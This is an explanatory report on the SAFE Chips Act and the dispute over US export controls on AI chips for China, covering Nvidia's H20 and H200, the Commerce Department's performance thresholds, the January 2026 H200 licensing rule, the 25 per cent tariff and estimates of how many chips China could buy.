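# The SAFE Chips Act and the dispute over freezing US export controls on AI chips for China

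## How the United States controls AI chip sales to China, and why senators wanted a freeze

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act (SAFE Chips Act, S. 3374) on 4 December 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that day that the bill would require the Commerce Department to deny, for 30 months, all requests to export AI chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if the chips were more advanced than those already available to buyers there. Four days later, President Trump announced that the American chipmaker Nvidia could sell China a far more powerful chip, the H200. A year later, Congress was adding a weaker, 18-month freeze to its annual defence bill.

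Much of the dispute is about who decides which chips China may buy. US law leaves that decision almost entirely to the president and his officials. In 2025, those officials blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April and were allowing them again by August. The senators behind the bill wanted to take the decision away from the administration temporarily.

### What AI chips do, and why China buys them abroad

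An AI chip is a data-centre processor that trains AI models or runs them. In training, a developer pushes vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts it until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Both jobs need a chip that can do an enormous number of calculations at once. Training is usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that the chip can move to and from its memory. This is because the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers again and again while it produces an answer. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) bases much of its comparison of Nvidia's chips on this distinction, which has also been central to the history of US limits.

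American companies design the best AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms build the machines TSMC uses. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, stresses that China struggles with quantity as much as design, because its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want. US and allied controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the country's leading chip plant is stuck at a manufacturing generation that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

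McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls, so his numbers deserve some care, but he chose assumptions that weaken his case. The Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with the plans of Huawei, China's main designer, put the company's output at 300,000 to 400,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected Nvidia to make four to five million. McGuire doubled the highest Huawei figure to 800,000 and still found that Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. Even the Chinese figure may overstate what Chinese factories produce, since TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

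Imports filled the gap in China's chip supply. Epoch AI, a research group, cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. In more recent work, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by roughly three to four years through 2030.

### Who sets the limits

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. Congress has given much of its power over exports to the executive branch, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department uses this power through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps a list of controlled products and decides which of them need an export licence. The decision depends on the product and its destination. A licence is government permission to send a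 controlled product to a given buyer or country.

Besides requiring a licence, the department chooses how to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows strong reasons to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Until January 2026, a presumption of denial applied to China for the H200 and similar chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes lawyers who regard that policy as "effectively barring" a sale. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the department clarified in October 2023 that it could still approve individual applications under the presumption.

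An administration that wants to allow more chip sales to China can raise the technical limits so that a chip no longer needs a licence, soften the review policy, or grant licences under the existing rules. Congress votes on none of these. The administration also doesn't have to announce a rule change in advance, because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) invokes this exemption. Congress did keep one restriction, a ban on charging fees for export licences, which became awkward later in 2025.

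### How the department measures a chip

The limits are numbers. The main one, total processing performance, measures a chip's speed:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Advertised speeds already include this doubling, so multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives the same result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A chip reaches the top limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

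Performance density is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a limit on it, a buyer could wire together many small chips that each fall under the limit on total performance.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its limits in October 2023, shows how the two measures combine. The chip manages 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Either way the result is the same:

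296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia built the H20 on the die of its H100, a much faster chip whose sale to China is restricted. HMC Tech lists that die at 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same figure.

| A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it has | The H20 |
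|---|---|
| total processing performance of 4,800 or more | 2,368, well under |
| total processing performance of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | dense enough, but 32 points too slow |
| total processing performance of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | fast enough, but not dense enough |

The H20 would have fallen under US export controls if it had been a little over 1 per cent faster. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) noticed this as soon as the specifications came out, and reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of the new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster at inference than the H100. This was possible because neither measure used in the controls counts memory bandwidth, and the H20 has a high bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted the fast memory that makes such speeds possible,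 but its rule covers memory as a separate product and exempts memory packaged with a processor.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In October 2022 the Commerce Department put export controls on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and the company responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. A year later the department controlled those too, and Nvidia followed with the H20. It sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, and would have shipped another $2.5 billion worth if the government had not stepped in.

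On 9 April, the department told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The department thus closed the gap in its own controls through a notice to one company. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia made the notice public on 15 April. The same day, the Institute for Progress published a call to block the H20, arguing that inference had become central to improving AI models and that the chip was unusually good at it. According to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a story carried by Fidelity, the think tank also alleged that the Chinese company Tencent had already put H20s into a training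 facility, "very likely in breach" of existing rules on supercomputers.

The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip worked as a ban in practice. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

The ban lasted about three months, until the administration announced in July that it would allow the sales. Fortune (2025) reported that licences began to go out that month, while Nvidia's annual report dates them to August. In August the administration also indicated that it expected 15 per cent of the proceeds from Nvidia, and the same from AMD, the other large American designer, for its comparable chip. This raised legal questions under the ban on licence fees and the Constitution's prohibition on taxing exports. The government never wrote the 15 per cent into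 a regulation.

The United States and China were holding trade talks during the same period. China had put new export curbs on rare earths, metals that technology companies everywhere depend on, and Washington wanted them lifted. In July, in a clear exchange, the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. There is less evidence that the H20 was part of the same bargain. The Jerusalem Post places the ban and its reversal against the background of the rare-earth curbs, and the timing fits, but this doesn't show that one was traded for the other. The pattern still alarmed former officials who had run the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, they said the United States had long refused to negotiate over security controls, and they saw the administration departing from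 that practice. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also criticised the H20 reversal.

Nvidia ultimately sold very few H20s to China. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip, and Beijing steered companies away from buying it. Khawam thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and hold out for something better. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, a little over 1 per cent of what the chip earned in the quarter before the ban. The reversal had little effect on China's computing power, but it mattered more as a precedent because it showed how quickly a limit could be removed.

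### The GAIN AI Act

Congress's first serious response was the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced AI chips. Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and four other senators, including Coons. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required a company seeking a licence to sell an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern to first advertise the chip to American buyers and give them at least 15 business days to ask for it. The company would then have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not foresee the sale causing one over the next year, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. Without this certification, the department would have had to refuse the licence.

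The bill used the department's limits on speed and density and added a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20, at roughly 4,000, would have far exceeded it. Sales of chips over the limits could still be allowed. If the exporter certified that no American buyer wanted the chips, the department would decide as it had before.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Americans were going short of chips. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill, argued that AI chips were scarce worldwide and that every one sold abroad was one the United States could not use. Nvidia's spokesperson replied, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, that the company never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist".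 If Nvidia was right about supply, the certificate should have meant little more than paperwork and delay. Nvidia also complained that the bill could let private Americans overturn the government's licensing decisions, and this objection is harder to dismiss. The text gives no private buyer a formal say over a licence, but a large enough American order would have had much the same effect.

The Senate added the measure to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill to which members of Congress often attach unrelated proposals. The measure was in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial, and the Senate passed the bill in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. The House had passed its own version in September, so negotiators from both chambers had to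 agree on a common text. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against the chip provision, and the negotiators left it out in December.

### Where things stood on 4 December 2025

By then the administration was considering whether to let China buy the H200, an Nvidia chip with roughly six times the H20's processing power. In November Trump had declined to let China buy a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, which is one generation ahead of the H200.

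Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December, then met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. He said that he supported export controls, but that they had not slowed China's progress in AI and that China would no longer take weakened chips. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) quotes him telling reporters, "They won't accept that." Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, called the discussion healthy. John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, did not attend and said he did not consider Huang an objective source on the question. Democrats were not invited, and Warren wanted Huang to testify in public.

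Ricketts and Coons filed their bill the next day, joined by two more of the GAIN AI Act's original sponsors, the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick. The GAIN AI Act would have let China buy chips that American buyers didn't take, if the department agreed. The new bill targeted the department's discretion, at a time when the president could approve H200 sales without Congress.

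## What the SAFE Chips Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would make the Commerce Department require a licence for every "advanced integrated circuit" going to an adversary country, and then "deny any application for such a license". This would end the department's discretion over these exports and, in effect, ban them through its own licensing system.

The SAFE Chips Act contains no waiver. The president could not set the ban aside by finding that a sale served the national interest, and the department could not approve a small or closely supervised shipment. An American or European company that wanted the chips for its own data centre in Shanghai would be refused, just as a Chinese company would. The act would go further than the earlier GAIN AI Act by making refusal a legal duty. The GAIN AI Act's text in the Congressional Record (2025) states only that US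 policy should be to deny licences for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more.

### Which buyers the ban covers

The bill takes its list of adversary countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) from a law on military purchasing, and adds Hong Kong and Macau. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It would therefore be illegal for a distributor in Singapore to send restricted chips to Shenzhen, or for a Chinese company that already had some to pass them to another Chinese company.

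The ban would also apply to buyers in any other country if they, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in an adversary country. A Beijing cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could not get the chips for a data centre there. Registering the company in the Cayman Islands would not help if its managers stayed in Beijing, because the rule depends on where the headquarters is. A Malaysian company with a Chinese minority shareholder that did not control it could still buy the chips, as long as they didn't go on to China.

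### Which chips it covers

The ban would apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not cover gaming chips, however fast. The department could still require licences for those chips under its existing rules, but it would be free to grant them.

A data-centre chip can fall under the ban in two ways, the first of which is through its classification. The department's list of controlled products has an entry for advanced chips, 3A090, and another for computers and other equipment that contain them, 4A090. The bill covers everything in these and related entries, along with anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". That phrase is presumably meant for chipmakers that redesign a product to fall below a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. It is vague, so the department would have to decide how similar a product must be to be covered.

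The bill also bans any chip that reaches at least one of six technical limits. Three are the department's existing limits on processing performance and density. The other three limit how fast data moves: memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips) and the sum of the two.

Testing real chips against these limits takes some care with the advertised numbers. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but this assumes a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the calculation. The official measure ignores the shortcut, which halves the figure. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the speed without it as 1,979 trillion, so the H200's total processing performance is:

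1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than three times the bill's top limit. The H200 also moves 4,800 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, and 900 to and from other chips. TweakTown gives the same chip-to-chip figure for the H20. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives figures for the B300, the strongest Blackwell chip at the time. The figures for AMD's MI308 are the ones AMD lists for the MI300X, the chip it derives from.

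| The bill bans a data-centre chip with | H20 | H200 | MI308, if its memory and links match the MI300X's | Blackwell B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total processing performance of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | 15,832 (over) | under, by design | about 60,000 (over) |
| total processing performance of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | too slow | over | under, by design | over |
| total processing performance of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | density only 2.9 | over | under, by design | over |
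| memory bandwidth of 4,100 GB/s or more | 4,000 | 4,800 (over) | 5,300 (over) | 8,000 (over) |
| interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | 900 | 900 | 896 | not needed for the result |
| memory and interconnect bandwidth of 5,000 GB/s or more combined | 4,900 | 5,700 (over) | 6,196 (over) | over |
| Result | allowed | banned | probably banned | banned |

The senators evidently set their limits to allow the H20, which falls 100 gigabytes a second below both the memory limit and the combined limit. The bill's memory limit is nearly three times that of the GAIN AI Act, which would have restricted the chip. The bill needs more than one kind of limit because a memory limit alone would not restrict the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia designed for China. MUFG puts the B30A's memory bandwidth at 4,000 gigabytes a second, no higher than the H20's, but its processing performance at about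 30,000.

The H20 falls within the bill's limits by so little that the definition of bandwidth could decide whether it is banned. The bill fixes the method for calculating processing performance and density as it stood on the day before enactment, so the department could not permit a chip by changing the formula. But it doesn't define either kind of bandwidth. Nvidia lists a separate connection of 128 gigabytes a second between the H200 and its host computer. If the H20 has the same connection and the department counted it, the H20's combined figure would be 5,028, and the bill would ban it. SemiAnalysis puts the H200's links at 450 gigabytes a second, half of Nvidia's figure of 900, apparently because it counts traffic in one direction only. The H20 would pass comfortably if counted that way. The H200 would fail under any of these methods. The sponsors presumably meant the H20 to pass, since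 they described the banned chips as those more powerful than the ones the department was then licensing.

The SAFE Chips Act would not remove the requirement for a US export licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China. That requirement has applied since April 2025, as the Institute for Progress points out, although Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* reported that Nvidia and AMD could go on shipping the H20 and MI308 to China without a licence. The Commerce Department would still decide on each application for chips below the bill's limits, and it could refuse them all.

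### Does AMD's MI308 pass?

Tom's Hardware also assumed, probably wrongly, that the MI308 meets all six limits. AMD made the chip by slowing the MI300X to comply with the US rules of the time, which limited processing performance and density but not memory bandwidth, so AMD had no regulatory reason to slow the memory. uSMART, a Hong Kong broker, writes that the MI308 has fewer processing cores and a lower clock speed than the MI300X but the same memory capacity, up to 192 gigabytes.

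Capacity doesn't determine bandwidth, so this isn't conclusive. But if the memory also runs at the MI300X's speed, the MI308 exceeds the bill's memory limit by 29 per cent and fails the combined test too. For the chip to pass, AMD would have had to slow the memory by about 23 per cent. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the MI308 and the H20 under a requirement that was largely about memory and interconnect bandwidth, which also suggests that the MI308 would fail.

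AMD already had approval to ship the MI308 to China when the senators introduced their bill, according to Asia Times. If the chip fails the bill's memory test, the bill would have banned a product that the administration was allowing, which the sponsors may not have intended.

### The "30-month freeze" has no end date

The bill's duty to deny licences has no end date. After 30 months, the Commerce Secretary gains the power to alter the technical limits that define an advanced chip. If the Secretary did nothing, the ban would continue on the same terms until Congress repealed it. News reports usually described the bill as a 30-month ban or freeze, though Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) more carefully said "at least 30 months".

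Before changing the limits, the Secretary would need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, which is made up of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee, which normally decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist. This requirement would stop Commerce from loosening the limits alone. But every member works for the president, so a president determined to allow sales could expect to get the votes.

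The Secretary would also have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee at least 30 days before publishing a change. The briefing must include:

- a description of the change and its expected publication date
- a detailed justification of why it is in the national interest
- an assessment of how the change, and the sales to China that follow, would affect the capabilities of leading Chinese AI companies
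- an assessment of how they would alter China's military, cyber and other offensive capabilities
- an analysis of how far the United States would keep its advantage over China in computing.

An administration would have to answer these questions before the chips were exported, and it would be hard to justify a large sale with good answers. However, the committees would have no vote. They would have a month to object publicly or try to pass a law, after which the Secretary could raise the limits to any level.

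The freeze would mainly prevent the department from loosening the controls, and the department could still tighten them. If it dropped the H200 from its own list during the 30 months, the bill's technical limits would still cover the chip. If it added a weaker chip to entry 3A090, the ban would apparently apply to that chip at once, because the bill refers to the entry without fixing its contents as of a particular date.

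The date of enactment affects which president could loosen the controls once the 30-month freeze ends. Had the bill become law in December 2025, the freeze would have ended in June 2028, while President Trump was still in office. If it became law in December 2026, the freeze would end in June 2029, five months after his term, and so would limit him for the rest of his presidency.

### What the bill leaves alone

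The bill orders the department to refuse applications, but not to revoke licences it has already granted. A company with a licence for H200s could probably keep using it after the bill became law. This gives sellers and buyers a reason to obtain licences early, and the bill becomes weaker the longer Congress takes to pass it.

Chinese companies could also keep renting computing power abroad, because the ban covers the movement of chips, not remote access to them. For example, a company in Shanghai could train a model over the internet on chips in an American-owned data centre in Japan. The rule on foreign subsidiaries would stop the company from owning that data centre, but it could still be the centre's largest customer.

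The bill also adds no new measures against smuggling, such as money for inspectors, chip tracking or heavier penalties. Yet the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025) names smuggling and legal exports as the two ways China obtains the advanced chips it cannot make. The bill would close the legal route and might make the illegal one more attractive. The Institute for Progress assumes in its forecasts that China would not need to smuggle Blackwell chips if it could buy a version of them legally. Other bills in Congress deal with smuggling and remote access.

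### The sponsors' reasons

Ricketts chairs the Senate subcommittee on East Asia, and Coons is its senior Democrat. Ricketts said that the United States leads China in AI largely because it has far more computing power, and that American companies make the best chips. The sponsors argued that China cannot make chips of the quality or in the quantity it needs, so refusing to sell it American chips preserves the US lead. They also linked the chips to China's military, which Beijing is modernising with the help of civilian technology.

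The Democrats emphasized values and alliances more. Coons said the winner of the AI race would determine whether the technology rested on "free thought and free markets" or on the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire wanted the United States to act with its closest allies, although the bill places no requirements on them. Andy Kim of New Jersey called on Congress to strengthen the export control system.

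Ricketts and Cotton both presented the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. This was shrewd, because it let Republicans vote to limit the president's discretion while claiming to support how he had used it. Their description was roughly accurate for the H20 and the H200 on 4 December 2025, when the department was licensing the H20 but not the H200. It was less accurate about the rules, because the existing policy allowed the department to approve an H200 sale if it saw good enough reasons, and the bill would remove that option. The bill may also differ from the existing policy on the MI308.

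That claim was out of date four days later, when Trump said that China could buy the H200. The bill would then have reversed his policy instead of preserving it.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee on the day of its introduction. BillTrack50's *S3374* lists four sponsors who joined later, the Republicans Jim Banks and Dan Sullivan and the Democrats Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren. The ten sponsors, five from each party, include both leaders of the GAIN AI Act. In June 2026 Congress Docket's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* still showed no action beyond the introduction and referral, and LegiPlex's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* lists no companion bill in the House. The Senate can act without the committee if no senator objects. It did so in May 2026 with another chip bill, which it removed from the committee and passed on the same day, as FastDemocracy's *Stop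 Stealing our Chips Act* records.

The committee returned to export controls on 3 December 2026 with a hearing at which Jensen Huang gave the public testimony Warren had requested a year earlier. That day its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, signalled for the first time that he supported a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill. A few days later, Banks said that Ricketts, Cotton and McCormick had export-control legislation "baked into" that bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

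The defence bill contains the weaker, 18-month freeze. S. 3374 will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

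## The H200 approval and the case for and against selling

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. According to JD Supra, the announcement also covered AMD's comparable MI325X, and the government wanted a 25 per cent fee in return. The decision followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. The SAFE Chips Act had been in committee for four days, and the administration was already abandoning the limits the bill's sponsors had promised to write into law.

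### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January. For the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The department could still refuse an applicant who met every condition, and applicants who failed to certify all the conditions remained subject to the presumption of denial.

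A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, clears both limits easily. The first limit seems to have been set to fit the MI325X, which AMD rates at about 2,615 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

2,615 × 8 = 20,920

This ceiling is more than four times the top processing limit in the SAFE Chips Act. It still excludes Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, even the cut-down B30A.

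Unlike the bill, the rule also defines interconnect bandwidth. Its definition counts traffic in both directions and includes the chip's connection to its host computer. Measured this way, the H20 would probably exceed the bill's combined limit.

Only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau get the softer review. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that shipments from other countries stay under the presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also remain under the old policy. As a result, a Chinese cloud company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

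The rule also caps a chip's exports to China at half the volume the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The cap discourages Nvidia from designing another chip just for China, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, or take factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The GAIN AI Act had a similar aim, but it would also have made the exporter offer the chips to Americans first.

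The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no blacklisted company will have remote access to them. It must tell the department how the buyer screens its own customers and secures the site, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export.

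Many of the safeguards rely on Chinese companies to report honestly. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once chips are in China, a buyer can pass them to another company, and Chinese law requires firms to help the military and security services. The researchers suggest technology that checks a chip's location, which could reveal that someone had moved it, but not who was using it over the internet. They also point out that the cap is only current policy, so the administration can change it or approve exports above it at any time.

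### The 25 per cent tariff

Trump imposed the government's 25 per cent charge on 14 January as an import tariff on the H200 and MI325X, separately from the Commerce Department's rule. Federal law bans fees for export licences, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, but the government may tax imports. Since the chips have to enter the United States for testing, it can collect the tariff when they arrive.

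CNAS says only that this "might plausibly" get around the constitutional ban. A court could decide that the tariff is an export tax in practice, especially if it applies only to chips bound for China and the government requires those chips to pass through the US. The government would argue that the tariff is due on entry, wherever the chips go next. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs, but they have little reason to challenge an arrangement that lets them sell to China.

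### Where the figure of 900,000 chips comes from

CNAS estimated that the cap would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. It started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. The H200 reached customers only in the second quarter of 2024, so CNAS attributed about two million of those sales to it. It then added AMD's MI325X, whose sales equaled another 97,000 H200s in computing power.

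To find the American share, CNAS used a survey of AI supercomputers from early 2025. The United States had 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power and other countries except China had 11.5 per cent, so CNAS put the US share outside China at about 85 per cent. Half of that share gives the cap:

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000

The 85 per cent figure is the weakest number here because it describes where AI chips of all kinds were, not where Nvidia shipped H200s. If the true share were ten percentage points lower, the cap would fall by about 105,000 chips. CNAS also assumed that American purchases of these older chips had nearly stopped and that the administration would approve only the two chips subject to the tariff. If the administration approved every chip the rule allows, the total could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

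Other estimates are close. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* also gives 900,000, but projects that the cap will rise at first by 150,000 a quarter as American sales continue. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the cap at up to one million. These estimates are not fully independent, since they all depend on outside estimates of Nvidia's sales.

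The comparison with Chinese output is much less certain. CNAS averaged two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, limited by memory supply, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted both forecasts to H200s by processing performance and got an average of 390,000. This implies that a 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H200, so the forecasts are equivalent to roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200s. The cap is therefore 1.6 to 3.9 times Chinese output, depending on the forecast. It is also a one-off allowance, while Chinese factories can produce more chips every year.

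### The arguments over selling

Nvidia responded to the SAFE Chips Act the day the senators introduced it. The Edge Singapore quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that "nonmilitary businesses everywhere should be able to choose the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. The company said this would support American jobs and national security.

The argument for selling depends on how hard it is for developers to switch chips. They write their programs for Nvidia's software and would have to redo much of that work to use Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei's software has fewer users to improve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a similar reason for the January rule, saying in a bureau statement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang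 told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Critics reply that Beijing won't allow this dependence to last. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has argued that China set out to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted them in 2022. CNAS expected Beijing to let in American chips while they were useful and to keep the option of cutting them off once Chinese chips were good enough. The sellers can answer that a government plan doesn't make Chinese companies' software work on new chips, and that a US ban would force Chinese developers to switch sooner.

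David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wanted to sell China chips less advanced than the best American ones, so that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei while the United States kept its lead. McGuire counters that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. If Huawei sells everything it makes anyway, each H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

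This reply is strong for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period. A guaranteed market helps Huawei raise money, plan factories and improve its software, even when it has more orders than it can fill. CNAS itself says that Beijing's mixed signals about H200 imports help Huawei keep growing, which fits the sellers' view that Huawei gains when American chips are hard to get.

Nvidia also argues that Chinese sales pay for research that keeps it ahead. Its 2026 results make this hard to believe at the current sales volume. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia reported that revenue for May to July 2026 had more than doubled from a year earlier to $96 billion, with very little from H200 sales to China. It also said that those sales lowered its profit margin and that supply, not demand, was limiting its growth.

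If supply limits chip sales, chips made for China may displace chips for Americans. CNAS points out that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process as Blackwell, and that TSMC's chief executive had described its most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron had also sold all their high-speed memory for 2026. Nvidia says it doesn't put foreign customers ahead of American ones. The rule requires the company to certify this, but CNAS doubts that any exporter could do so credibly during a shortage.

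The critics' main concern is security. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision a significant change, because US policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January 2026 that the sales would speed up China's military modernisation. Huang had said in 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut them off, but CNAS cites research showing that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from China's military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. The military could therefore benefit from H200s bought by its contractors.

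CNAS concedes that the US lead will grow even with the H200 sales if American computing power keeps tripling every year and exports to China stay fixed. It still expects the sales to do harm, and it worries more about what would follow if chipmakers used the approval as a precedent to seek permission to sell Blackwell chips.

### What reached China in 2026

From the start, Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy H200s. In January, customs officials reportedly told import agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. It published no formal ban, so it could change course quietly. Gadget Review's *US Weighs 75K Cap Per Chinese Customer on Nvidia H200 Chips* reported that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China nearly three months after the approval. US officials were also considering a limit of 75,000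 chips per Chinese customer.

By May, the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Chinese officials told some companies that they could buy a limited number of the chips for training models, but Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the American cap.

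Sales rose during the year but stayed small for a company of Nvidia's size:

| Nvidia's quarter | Licensed H200 and related sales to China |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | under 1 per cent of $89 billion in data-centre revenue, so less than $0.9 billion |
| August to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | none in Nvidia's forecast |

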